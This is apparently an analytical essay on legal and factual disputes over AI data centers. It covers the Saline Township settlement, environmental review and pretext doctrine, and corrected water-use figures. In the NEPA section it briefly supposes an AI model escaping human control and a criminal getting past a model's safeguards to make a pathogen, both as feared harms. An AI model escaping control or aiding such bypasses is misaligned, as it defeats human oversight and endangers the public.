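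On October 1 the board voted four to one to settle. Under the terms in The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*, the developer could use the land only for a data center and farming, and couldn't build a power plant there or use evaporative cooling that consumes a lot of water. It would have to pay to repair neighbors' wells if its water use dried them up. It also agreed to pay $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund, as Planet Detroit (2025) reported. A county judge signed the settlement as a consent judgment, which has the force of a court order.

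Fred Lucas, another lawyer for the township, said the vote "was not a choice between do we want it or not," according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). The trustees were just as unhappy as the residents. One trustee, a farmer, told a meeting that he hated the project but the township didn't have the money to fight such big companies. Zink said the developer had promised to walk away if the board voted no. "We voted no. They sued us," she said in The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*.

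The settlement also kept voters from overturning the decision. When a resident asked about a referendum, Lucas explained that a referendum can overturn a rezoning but not a consent judgment. Planet Detroit reported that a judge refused to let Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, join the lawsuit to challenge the settlement. The Sun Times News reported that the board later voted five to zero to return the land to farm zoning, although Landry had told it that this would not stop the data center.

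Major construction was under way by April 2026 (Michigan Public, *Saline Township data center*, 2026), although Michigan's attorney general was still appealing the approval of the project's power contracts. The campus is for Oracle and OpenAI, and its size is 1,383 megawatts (CBS News, *$16 billion data center campus in Saline Township secures financing, construction underway*). Business and state leaders held a groundbreaking ceremony in June, and the first part should open in early 2027 (WVPE, *Company leaders optimistic "responsible development" of Saline data center will set example*, 2026).

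The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders see Saline as part of a pattern. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they argue that opponents mostly stop speculative, early-stage proposals that might never have been built, while well-funded, advanced projects can overcome opposition. Saline fits the pattern, but it is one small township, and a richer county might have fought. No court decided whether the refusal was lawful.

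A board that had openly refused because AI might kill everyone would have been in a worse position. That reason applies equally to every acre in the township, so giving it would have come close to admitting the total exclusion the plaintiffs alleged. The settlement also helped people like Walt far more than it could have helped Denise. A developer can pay to fix a well, but none of the reported terms dealt with what OpenAI may train there.

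### Writing the standards in advance

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, publishes advice for local governments that want their refusals to withstand challenges. Its *Local Interventions* accepts that existing law or politics will prevent some of them from banning data centers outright. It recommends that those governments instead set local goals for matters such as water, energy, heat, air pollution and public health, and reject any application that doesn't comply. To make that possible, it advises them to require a conditional-use permit for every data center, put noise limits in their zoning ordinances and pass separate rules on water and energy.

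This advice makes sense given how permit decisions work. Suppose the invented county requires only that a data center be "compatible" with its neighbors, and the board refuses the campus because Walt and Denise expect it to be loud. The developer can call that guesswork. If the code instead limits noise to 50 decibels at the nearest house, and the developer's own study predicts 58, the board can cite the study and a judge can check the prediction against the limit.

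The drawback is that the board would find it very hard to refuse a developer whose study predicts 45 decibels. Clear standards help people whose objection is really about noise, because the standards either stop the project or make it quieter. They are less reliable for Owen, who would want to stop even a silent campus. They also give him a stronger reason to talk about decibels, since the code's noise limit is now most likely to decide the case.

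AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* objects that the building boom rests on speculative demand, concentrates corporate power and expands a technology that companies use largely for surveillance. AI Now publishes these objections alongside its advice on noise and water, so anyone can see why it wants fewer data centers. A county that adopted only the noise and water rules would leave the wider objections out of its record, whatever its officials privately thought of AI.

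AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Rezoning Processes That Transform Agricultural Districts into Data Center Developments* recommends that communities forbid converting farmland into data centers and uses Saline as its example. But Saline was legally vulnerable because it had no land where such a project could go. A Michigan township that followed this advice without zoning another site for data centers would risk the same kind of lawsuit.

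### Can environmental review reach what a model does?

When a project needs a federal permit, federal money or federal land, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires the federal agency involved to study the environmental consequences before it decides. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a law firm's summary of the latest major case, describes NEPA as purely procedural. An agency can conclude that a harm is serious and still approve the project.

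Many data centers never need this kind of review. But suppose the invented campus would fill some wetlands, so the developer needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. Denise could ask the Corps to study what the models might do.

The best-known precedent on fear comes from Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where one reactor partly melted down in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later considered letting the owner restart the undamaged reactor beside it. People Against Nuclear Energy, a local residents' association, argued that a restart would cause severe psychological harm and damage the stability of nearby communities. The commission decided not to take evidence on these alleged harms, according to FindLaw's copy of the case.

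In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the commission. It held that NEPA concerns the physical environment and covers an effect only if it has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a physical change. A risk isn't a physical change because the harm hasn't happened yet, and distress caused by a risk is too far removed from any physical change. The Court added that people who object to a policy should pursue their objections through politics, not environmental review.

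The commission had already considered the risk of an accident, and the ruling meant only that it didn't have to study the harm done by worrying about one. By the same reasoning, an agency wouldn't have to study the sleep Denise is already losing over AI, but the ruling doesn't settle whether it must study the catastrophe she fears.

An agency can also leave out of its environmental review any effects that it has no power to prevent. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), a federal safety agency was writing rules for Mexican trucks after the president had decided to let them operate across the United States. Opponents wanted the agency to study the trucks' exhaust. The Court ruled unanimously that the agency didn't have to, because it couldn't have kept out trucks that met the safety rules. Denise might answer that the Corps can refuse a wetland permit and that its regulations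 require it to weigh the general welfare. But a judge would probably doubt that Congress meant the Corps to supervise AI.

Two appeals courts have disagreed about whether an agency must study harms that depend on someone committing a crime. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a utility wanted to store spent nuclear fuel at its Diablo Canyon plant in California, and a local group asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study a terrorist attack on the storage site. The commission refused, partly because it thought an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision and partly because nobody could quantify the chance of one. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected both reasons. Radiation from an attack would be a physical harm, so *Metropolitan Edison* didn't settle the matter. The commission could ignore an attack only if the possibility was remote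 and highly speculative, which was hard to claim while it was working to protect nuclear plants from terrorists. The opponents won an additional study, which found no significant impact, and the project kept its license.

The Third Circuit took the opposite view in 2009. New Jersey wanted the commission to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek reactor before renewing its license. The judges found the connection between the renewal and an attack too weak to require the study, because an attack would require a criminal to act and the government agencies that guard against terrorism to fail. They also noted that the commission doesn't control the airspace.

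The Supreme Court narrowed these reviews further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Environmental groups and a Colorado county sued, and a lower court found that the board should have studied more of the effects of drilling at one end and refining at the other. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0. As Kranz and Perls (2025) explain in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, an agency need not analyze the effects of upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or place, or outside its control. Courts must also defer substantially to agencies when reviewing these studies. Justice Sotomayor, writing for three of the eight justices, agreed with the result on the narrower ground that it already followed from earlier cases.

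Denise's pathogen scenario is a weak argument under these rulings. After the Corps issued the permit, someone would have to build the campus and train a model there. A company would then have to release the model, possibly from servers in another state, and a criminal would have to get past its safeguards and make the pathogen. Under the Third Circuit's reasoning, the criminal's act would end the inquiry. Under the Ninth Circuit's it might not, but the argument that won in 2006 relied on the commission's own preparations for an attack, and an agency that issues wetland permits hasn't been preparing for an AI catastrophe. The model's release also looks like the kind of separate event that *Seven County* lets an agency leave out of its review.

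A model escaping human control comes closer to counting as an effect of the project. It requires no criminal, and it could begin inside the building while the machines do what the developer installed them to do. The majority in *Seven County* accepted that a project's own effects can count even if they appear far away or years later, such as pollution that drifts downwind. A lawyer could argue that an escaped model is more like that pollution than like an oil well drilled by someone else. But there is no agreed way to estimate how much one campus raises the chance of an escape. If the Corps concluded that the link was too speculative to study, a judge would almost certainly defer to it, and even if the judge didn't, Denise would win only a study.

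California, New York and some other states have their own environmental review laws, which also apply to many local decisions. These laws can be more demanding than NEPA. California agencies, for instance, must reduce significant harms where feasible. But under California's guidelines, an agency that finds an effect too speculative to evaluate should note that and move on, and an agency could reach that finding about either of Denise's scenarios.

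### How England handles the same objection

England doesn't have the sharp American distinction between permits and rezonings, because a developer there needs planning permission for a new building of this size even if the land is already industrial. The council has to follow its development plan unless "material considerations" justify departing from it. A consideration can be material only if it relates to the use and development of land. If it does, the council decides how much weight to give it, and judges rarely interfere. In 2019 the UK Supreme Court ruled that, under this test, a council couldn't count a wind-turbine developer's promise to pay part of its income into a community fund. By the same reasoning, an English council probably couldn't have counted Saline's $2 million community fund in the project's favor.

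English law gives public fear more weight than *Metropolitan Edison* does. The leading case comes from Newport, in south Wales, when Wales and England shared the same planning law. Newport's council refused permission for a chemical waste plant that frightened local people. The government allowed the company's appeal and ordered the council to pay costs, reasoning that fears without a sound factual basis could never justify a refusal. In 1997 the Court of Appeal held that this was a legal error, because genuine public fear can be a material consideration even if the evidence doesn't support it, and may occasionally be enough to justify a refusal.

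Denise could therefore make a stronger objection in England by citing her fear than by citing her predictions. She would still have to connect the fear to the use of the land. That was easy in Newport, where people feared chemicals at a plant near their homes. It is harder if she is just as afraid of a campus 500 miles away.

English law is also more open to distant effects. In *Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered a plan to extract more oil at a site in Surrey. The environmental assessment covered greenhouse gases from the site but not from burning the oil. The court ruled by three votes to two that the assessment should have covered both, even though other people would burn the oil elsewhere. Everyone agreed that the oil would inevitably be burned as fuel, and the council could have estimated the emissions. As with NEPA, the council could still have approved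 the project after a proper assessment.

That reasoning would remove one of Denise's problems, since the harm wouldn't have to happen near the campus. But the majority distinguished oil from a material such as steel, which has so many uses that nobody can sensibly estimate the eventual emissions when a steelworks applies for permission. A frontier model is more like steel, because people will use it for tutoring, programming and much else, and a catastrophe is far from inevitable. An English council might be able to give some weight to fear of AI. But if it refused a campus for that reason alone, it should expect the developer to appeal to the national government, which revised its planning policy in December 2024 to tell councils to make room for data centers.

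## What does the law do when the stated reason is not the real one?

If someone at a hearing complains about noise when their real worry is AI, the law treats them very differently depending on whether they sit on the board or are speaking to it. Board members exercise public power, so courts sometimes ask whether their stated reason was a pretext, meaning an official reason that hides the real one. Residents are petitioning their government, so courts hardly ever ask about their motives. Both rules grew out of older disputes in which people gave one reason because the law barred them from relying on another.

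### California's halt on nuclear plants

States once faced much the same temptation over nuclear power that towns now face over data centers, which is to give a reason other than the real one. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, only the federal government may regulate radiation safety at a nuclear plant, but states still decide whether they need the plant and whether it is worth the money. Federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law that regulates radiation safety. Reilly observed in the *Indiana Law Journal* that state and local governments didn't want nuclear development because the public was afraid of radiation, the very subject those governments weren't allowed to regulate.

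In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until there was a proven, federally approved way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. Two utilities sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice Byron White agreed with the utilities that a halt based on safety would have been illegal. But California said it was worried about cost. The pools of water where plants kept their used fuel were filling up, and a plant with nowhere to put its fuel might have to shut down. Nobody could estimate the cost of permanent disposal until the federal government chose a method. The Court accepted this explanation.

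The utilities had decent evidence that legislators were worried about more than cost. Legislators had passed the law as an alternative to Proposition 15, a ballot initiative that would have restricted nuclear plants because of the threat to California's land and people. A companion law ordered a study of whether building reactors underground was necessary for public health and safety. But a legislative committee had written at the time that the waste problem was "largely economic."

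White didn't think the justices should try to determine the true motive, because legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons. He also thought it would be pointless, because California could have stopped every new plant anyway by rejecting each one on economic grounds. If states were misusing that power, Congress could take it away.

Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, thought California shouldn't have needed an economic reason. As he read the statute, Congress had made nuclear power available to the states without forcing any of them to use it, so a state could turn it down because its people feared a meltdown. His rule would have removed the incentive that the majority's rule gave states to hide that fear.

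### Should judges look for the hidden motive?

The justices returned to this problem 36 years later and couldn't agree on an answer. Coles Hill, Virginia, sits on the largest known uranium deposit in the country. Virginia put a temporary ban on uranium mining in 1982, extended it the next year and never lifted it. Federal regulators control milling, which extracts the uranium from the ore, and the storage of the radioactive waste left over, but not mining on private land. A company that wanted to mine the deposit argued that Virginia had banned the mining to prevent the milling and the waste. For the purposes of its motion to dismiss, Virginia accepted that this was true.

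Virginia won *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019) in the Supreme Court by six votes to three, but the six split evenly on the reasoning. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three of them, said that preemption should generally depend on "what the State did, not why it did it." He argued that if judges regularly searched for hidden motives, legislators would hide their reasons instead of debating openly, lawyers would question them under oath about their thinking, and one state's law could be upheld while another's identical law was struck down. He also asked what a judge should do about a legislator who had a forbidden motive but would have voted the same way without it, and how many legislators must have a forbidden motive to invalidate a law.

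Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg and two colleagues agreed only that Virginia should win. She reasoned that the state had authority over mining, so its reasons for banning it didn't matter. She thought Gorsuch's warnings against examining lawmakers' motives went well beyond what the case required. In her view, it could be right to ask about a state law's purpose when the law deals with something the federal government closely regulates, such as building a nuclear plant.

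Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting with two others, thought the ruling invited evasion. According to the opinions on FindLaw, he complained that a state could now undermine federal nuclear policy as long as it wasn't "boneheaded enough to express its real purpose in the statute." He cited laws Utah had passed to try to keep out a nuclear waste facility. They restricted a county from giving the facility police, fire and garbage services, and made its owners' shareholders personally liable for its debts. A federal appeals court struck those laws down in 2004.

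Another of his examples, *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), is closer to a board that talks about noise when it means AI. Vermont had passed a law requiring the legislature's approval for the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant to keep running. Legislators knew they weren't allowed to act on safety grounds, and at a committee hearing one of them suggested finding another word for it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Vermont and New York, concluded that the state's other reasons were a cover and struck down the law. Entergy, the owner, closed the plant at the end of 2014 anyway because it was losing money.

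Gorsuch and Roberts both identified real problems. If a law forbids a reason and judges never look for it, officials only have to keep it out of the text. If judges do look, officials also have to keep it out of their hearings and emails. Blackmun's approach avoids both problems by letting officials state the reason openly, but it was unavailable once the majority had ruled that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety. Since no opinion in *Virginia Uranium* won a majority, lower courts still have no clear rule on when to ask about motive.

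### The census question

The justices did reject a false reason ten days later, in a case about an executive decision. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

Internal documents undermined this account. Ross had begun working on the question about a week after he took office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His staff had tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and another part of the Justice Department to ask for the data before they found an office that would. In the Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Roberts concluded that the only reason Ross had given seemed contrived. The Benton Institute's *Supreme Court puts census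 citizenship question on hold* quotes his opinion: "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise."

Roberts also wrote, for a different group of five justices, that the evidence was good enough to support adding the question. Ross lost because he hadn't given his real reason for a decision he might otherwise have been allowed to make. The ruling sent the matter back to his department, which could try again with a better explanation. But little time was left before the forms had to be printed, and the administration dropped the question.

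An official with a hidden motive can still win in court. The Supreme Court said that judges may not reject an agency's stated reasons just because it may also have had unstated ones. They should ordinarily judge the explanation the agency gave at the time, using the documents it had then, and they need a strong showing of bad faith before questioning officials about their real motives. In the census case, the government had agreed to hand over more than 12,000 pages of internal material. Roberts said, according to Courthouse News, that it was rare to review so extensive a record of such a decision, and that it should be rare.

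The case applied federal administrative law, which doesn't bind a county board. But its reasoning fits a permit decision fairly well, because the board also has to give reasons and support them with evidence. A rezoning is more like the California and Virginia laws, since judges are reluctant to treat one member's reason as the board's.

### Health fears at cell-tower hearings

Towns have had a similar argument about cell towers, which many people worried would make them ill by emitting radio waves. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars state and local governments from refusing an antenna because of the environmental effects of its emissions, as long as those emissions meet federal limits. Courts apply this rule to health effects too. A town can still refuse an antenna because it would be ugly, for example, but it must do so in writing and have substantial evidence in the record.

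*Cellular Telephone v. Town of Oyster Bay* (1999) began when AT&T applied to put antennas on existing water towers in a Long Island town. Most of the residents who spoke were worried about their health. The town refused the permits and defended its decision on other grounds, including appearance. The Second Circuit set aside the health testimony and considered the other objections. A few people had complained in general terms about how the antennas would look, and some of them didn't seem to know what AT&T had proposed. The judges held that these complaints weren't enough to support the refusal and upheld an order requiring the town to issue the permits.

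A resident's complaint about the look of the antennas failed because neither she nor the town had backed it up. The judges therefore didn't need to decide whether anyone had been insincere. She might honestly have disliked both the radio waves and the antennas' appearance.

In *AT&T Wireless v. City of Carlsbad* (2003), a federal trial court in California held that indirect health concerns couldn't support refusing an antenna any more than direct ones could. Residents' claim that an antenna will lower the value of their homes, for example, sounds like an ordinary zoning objection. But if buyers will pay less only because they are afraid of the emissions, the objection depends on the fear that Congress told towns to ignore.

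Opponents with real evidence about appearance can still win. Also in 1999, the Second Circuit upheld a refusal to allow three new towers in the town of Ontario, New York, where the planning board had studied their visual impact and concluded that the area didn't need all three. The main difference from the earlier case, which the same court decided under the same statute, was how much evidence the board had apart from anyone's health fears.

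One forbidden reason in a board's written decision may be enough to make the decision unlawful. Loudoun County, Virginia, which now has more data centers than almost anywhere else, once refused a cell tower disguised as a bell tower, and the board's several reasons included the effect of radio emissions. In *T-Mobile Northeast v. Loudoun County* (2014), the Fourth Circuit held that refusing the tower on that ground violated federal law, even though the board had also given reasons that the law allowed.

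Together these rulings give opponents of cell towers a strong incentive to object that the towers spoil views and to keep quiet about their health fears, and lawyers commonly advise them to do so. The statute was meant to stop towns from acting on a fear that federal regulators consider unfounded, but people still have that fear, so they raise other objections at the hearing.

### When talk of AI could endanger a refusal

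The law is more lenient toward objections based on fear of AI than toward those based on fear of radio waves. Congress hasn't reserved AI safety for federal regulators as it did radiation safety, and it hasn't barred towns from refusing a data center over what its models might do. AI risk is merely irrelevant to most permits, and an irrelevant remark at a hearing usually doesn't undermine the board's decision if the board has a sound reason of its own.

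Suppose the invented campus needs only a permit, and the developer's own study predicts more noise than the county's code allows. Denise and thirty other people talk about human extinction, and two board members say that they are frightened too. The board refuses the permit and cites the noise study. The developer's lawyer could call the noise a pretext, but the refusal would probably survive. A judge who followed the census case wouldn't reject a valid reason just because some board members had another one in mind.

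Now suppose the developer installs quieter fans and a new study puts the campus under the noise limit. The board stops talking about noise and asks for a traffic study, which finds no problem. It then refuses the permit, saying the campus would harm the area's "rural character," although it approved a warehouse of about the same size on the same road a year earlier. In an email, one member tells another that they need something other than AI to put in the resolution. A judge might well find the stated reason contrived. More likely, the judge would overturn the refusal without considering motive, because the board has so little evidence that the campus would harm rural character.

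In practice, most pretexts would probably fail because the evidence for the stated reason is weak. A judge can then reject the decision without looking for a hidden reason. If the evidence is good, most judges would rather not look for one, even if they doubt the board's honesty. Talk about AI therefore does the most damage when the stated reason is plausible but thinly supported, because the judge has to decide how much to trust the people who gave it.

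A 1977 zoning case, *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, suggests what evidence a suspicious judge would consider. A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing, and the Supreme Court had to decide how to prove that race was the reason. It told judges to consider the events leading up to the decision, any departure from the usual procedures or standards, and what officials had said at the time. Even if race had played a part, the village could try to prove that it would have made the same decision without it. The Court found too little proof of a racial motive, and the housing developer lost on that point. The Constitution doesn't protect AI developers as it protects people from racial discrimination, so this test wouldn't apply directly to a data center. But a data center developer's lawyer would look for the same kinds of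 evidence, and would probably find some through a public records request before suing.

The board would be making a mistake if it listed "AI may cause a catastrophe" as one of five reasons for a permit decision. Some courts would uphold the decision if the other four reasons were good enough. Others would send it back for the board to reconsider without the improper reason, which gives the developer another chance and costs the county more in legal fees. Listing the same reason is less risky in a rezoning, where members have much wider discretion.

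Residents' remarks are less likely than officials' remarks to undermine a refusal in court. A board doesn't adopt speakers' motives by listening to them. If it did, a developer could defeat any refusal by citing the most extreme speaker at the hearing. Residents' remarks matter mainly when the board has no other evidence, as in Oyster Bay. If Walt's side has a good noise study, Denise can say what she is afraid of without doing much harm to his case. If nobody has a study, the board may be tempted to treat general complaints as evidence, and it will then matter that most of them were about AI.

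Congress could change this by barring towns from refusing data centers on grounds of AI safety, which would make it riskier than it is now for opponents to be candid about their worries. Lawyers would then go through each hearing as they did the one in Oyster Bay, setting aside everything people had said about AI and asking whether the remaining evidence was enough to support a refusal. If the new law followed the wording of the 1996 statute, a board that had listed AI among its reasons could lose as Loudoun County did. Even an appraiser's finding that homes near the campus would lose value might not count if buyers were staying away out of fear of AI.

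### Railroads, truckers and the right to petition

The law is far more lenient toward people who aren't officials. The main case concerns a campaign that was much more deceptive than anything Owen does. By the early 1950s, railroads in the eastern United States were losing freight to long-distance trucks. A group of them hired a public relations firm to turn the public and state governments against heavy trucks. The firm wrote material attacking truckers and had it published under the names of civic groups and individuals who seemed independent. The railroads paid for it and hid their involvement. The campaign succeeded in Pennsylvania, where the governor vetoed a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads.

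The truckers sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies and cartels. They said the railroads didn't care about the public and wanted only to destroy the truckers as competitors, and the trial judge agreed. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the railroads. Justice Hugo Black wrote that people's right to ask the government for what they want can't depend on their motives. People often seek laws that would help them and hurt their rivals. If that were illegal, officials would lose a valuable source of information, and the people with the most at stake would have to keep quiet.

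Black called the deception through front groups "reprehensible" but said it made no difference under the Sherman Act, which regulates trade, not political ethics.

The Court left an exception for a campaign that is a "sham," and later cases have kept it narrow. In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), smaller trucking companies accused larger competitors of opposing their license applications one after another, whether or not the larger companies had any grounds. The Court let the smaller companies sue because, if the accusation was true, the larger ones were using the proceedings to keep rivals from getting a fair hearing. In 1993 the Court added that a lawsuit can't be a sham unless it is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person bringing it could expect to win. A judge considers the person's motive only if the lawsuit is baseless.

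A zoning dispute shows how little this exception covers. A billboard company that controlled most of the market in Columbia, South Carolina, lobbied the city for limits on new billboards, which kept out a competitor. In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), the Court held that the lobbying wasn't a sham because the company sincerely wanted the city to pass the limits, even though its reasons were selfish.

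Owen is safe under this test. He wants the board to refuse the campus, he tells the truth about the noise, and his unspoken reason doesn't matter legally. An antitrust suit against him would make little sense anyway, because he isn't competing with the developer, but lower courts have used the same principle to protect petitioners from other kinds of claims. His position would be weaker if his group filed a dozen appeals that it knew had no merit, hoping the delay would make the developer's lenders pull out. A court could penalize the group for that, and the developer might sue for abuse of process.

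Carla faces more legal risk because she is lying about the water. In *California Motor Transport*, the Court observed that the law tolerates misrepresentations in politics that it doesn't protect when officials are judging a case. A rezoning is mostly political, and elected members are expected to hear exaggerated claims and check them. A permit hearing is closer to a trial. Some boards put speakers under oath, and Carla could be committing perjury if she gave her false figure there. At most hearings, though, the most likely consequence is that the developer's engineer will correct her.

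Pete's arrangement resembles the railroads' most closely, because an out-of-state donor is paying for a campaign that appears under the name of a residents' association. The Constitution gives him some protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. But governments can require many kinds of lobbyists and political campaigns to disclose their funders, so whether Pete may keep his donor secret depends on where he lives and what the money pays for.

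The courts had practical reasons for these rules. Judges aren't good at determining why people act, and a developer who could question every opponent under oath about his motives would soon scare most of them off. Those are good reasons for judges not to investigate Pete, but they don't give his neighbors a reason to stop asking who paid for the bus. If the developer sued him, *Noerr* would give him a strong defense, even though the Court in that case called conduct very like his reprehensible.

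## Which local objections are true?

People at a hearing can check what Pete and Owen say about the building much more easily than they can find out who is paying Pete or why Owen came. A speaker can't honestly make a claim without grounds to believe it. Complaints about water, electricity bills, noise and air pollution are each true of some data centers, but badly wrong versions of all four also circulate.

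### How much water is a lot?

Since 2006, Google has run data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,200 people. In 2025 they used nearly 550 million gallons of water, almost 40 percent of the city's water use, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026). Their share was 12 percent in 2012, according to Ehrlich's *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026).

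A typical household customer in The Dalles uses 8,000 gallons a month, according to Columbia Community Connection's *The Dalles faces a $259 million water rebuild* (2026), so Google used about as much as 5,700 households. Google has instead said that its data centers in The Dalles use as much water as 1.8 golf courses in the dry Southwest. But the nine-hole course in The Dalles uses only about 20 million gallons a year, according to WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. That was less than 6 percent of Google's local use at the time, so an equally accurate comparison would have been more than 16 golf courses, or about 27 by 2025.

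All 550 million gallons came through the city's pipes. Power plants also evaporate water generating electricity for data centers, and many alarming totals include it. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, estimates that cooling inside data centers accounts for only about 15 percent of the water AI consumes in the United States. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, estimate that data centers evaporate roughly three quarters of the water they take in, which in The Dalles would be about 410 million gallons. If the national split held there, power plants would evaporate another 2.3 billion gallons. The true figure could be very different, because the Northwest gets much of its electricity from dams and researchers disagree about how to count evaporation from reservoirs. But little or none of that water would come from the city's supply,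 so a resident who added it to Google's total would overstate how much the city has to provide.

A yearly total is also a poor guide to whether a town's pumps and treatment plant can meet demand. Google averages about 1.5 million gallons a day in The Dalles, but it needs more in hot weather. Han and colleagues found that the part of the water system serving one of Google's data centers delivers 2.21 times its daily average on the busiest day. If Google's use in The Dalles rises by the same proportion, it needs about 3.3 million gallons that day. That is a third of the whole city's 2021 capacity, which was 9.9 million gallons a day according to Columbia Community Connection's *TD Councilors to mull massive water upgrade for Google*.

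The Dalles isn't running out of water. Columbia Gorge News reported that a city official told a councilor the data centers hadn't created significant capacity problems. But the city's plan projects that demand on the busiest days will eventually exceed the reliable supply unless the city adds new sources and storage, and that most of the growth in demand will come from businesses and industry. The typical monthly water bill will rise from about $55 to about $152 by 2044. Residents who blame Google for the whole increase are mistaken, since much of the money will replace a treatment plant and pipes that are 75 to 80 years old. Google also paid for $28 million of new water works (Google, 2026), though it got large tax breaks as part of the deal.

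The gap between average and peak use can be much wider. Han and colleagues describe a Wisconsin data center that uses about 23,000 gallons on an average day, or 8.4 million gallons a year, which is less than half of what the golf course in The Dalles uses. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) identifies the data center as Microsoft's. The company asked for 700,000 gallons a day of capacity because it cools some of its servers with water on the hottest days. A developer who mentioned only the yearly total would be hiding the main burden on the town, but opponents would exaggerate that total about thirtyfold if they multiplied 700,000 by 365.

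When asked about water, developers often say they use a "closed loop," roughly the message that reassured voters in the Rainey Center's poll. The claim can be true but misleading. A closed loop carries heat away from the chips, but other equipment must then release that heat outdoors, and it may evaporate water to do so. Han and colleagues describe a data center that recirculates the same water past its servers but has still reserved 8 million gallons a day for the hottest weather. Dry fans can release the heat instead, but this takes more electricity. Technology companies say that cooling with water cuts a data center's power demand by 25 to 35 percent, especially in summer. A town that wins a promise of waterless cooling may therefore put more strain on its grid.

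### The thousandfold error in *Empire of AI*

In her bestselling book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao made a famous false claim about data centers and water. She wrote that a data center Google had proposed in Cerrillos, on the edge of Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as all 88,000 residents, some of whom were fighting the project. Google had told regulators that the data center could use 169 liters of drinking water a second, or about 5.33 billion liters a year. Hao divided this by the 5,097,946 liters that residents had supposedly used in 2019 and got 1,045.

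Masley noticed that the figure for Cerrillos gave each resident about 0.2 liters of water a day, when an adult needs to drink at least two. He suspected the figure was really in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters. Hao (2025) investigated with a Chilean collaborator and confirmed that the government document she had relied on said "liters" where it should have said cubic meters. With the right units, the ratio is 1.045.

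Hao thanked Masley, took full responsibility and said that checking whether the numbers were plausible would have prevented the mistake. The corrected sentence says the data center "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos." Masley praised her for being direct. WIRED (2025) described him as the head of an effective altruism organization in Washington, so the correction came from someone in a movement where many people fear AI.

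They still disagree about the 169 liters, the most Google would have been permitted to draw. Masley pointed out that Google's data centers in The Dalles had a similar limit and used only about 20 percent of it, or 275 million gallons a year. At that rate, the Chilean data center would have used about a fifth as much water as the residents. (His post mistakenly converts 3.8 million liters a day to 1.767 billion a year; the correct figure is about 1.39 billion.) Hao kept the maximum because experts disagree on how much to subtract, and because companies can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain.

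The Dalles now supports Hao's point better than Masley's. Google has added buildings there, and its use has doubled to 39 percent of the limit. The same percentage in Cerrillos would be about two fifths of what the residents use. Hao's sentence is accurate because Hao wrote "could," but a speaker who repeated it as a prediction would probably be wrong.

Hao also corrected a passage saying that AI could "consume" up to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she cited had given that figure for withdrawals, and power plants return most of the water they withdraw. The researchers estimated that consumption, meaning water that evaporates, would be about a tenth as large.

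### What national averages leave out

Masley usually responds to alarm about water by comparing data centers with everything else that uses it. Willison's *The AI water issue is fake* quotes his calculation that American data centers consumed about 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater in 2023. In Bateman and Masley's interview *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (2026), he also rejects the popular claim that every chatbot question uses a bottle of water. He says the researcher behind that claim now thinks current models use about 30 times less.

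These are good answers to the claim that AI is using up the country's water. They don't help a county whose own supply is short, because moving water long distances is rarely practical. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center applicant asked for about 6 million gallons a day, and a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water." According to Han and colleagues, the upgrades needed for new industry and other growth there could raise water rates by 33 percent in two years. Masley knows of only one community, probably this one, where data centers have raised water bills. He says it needed a new treatment plant a few years earlier than it otherwise would have.

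Data centers' share of local water use varies widely, even within one state. In Hillsboro, Oregon, data centers received 1.76 percent of the city's water in 2025 (City of Hillsboro, 2026). Masley's general claim that data centers account for little of local water use is true of Hillsboro but not of The Dalles.

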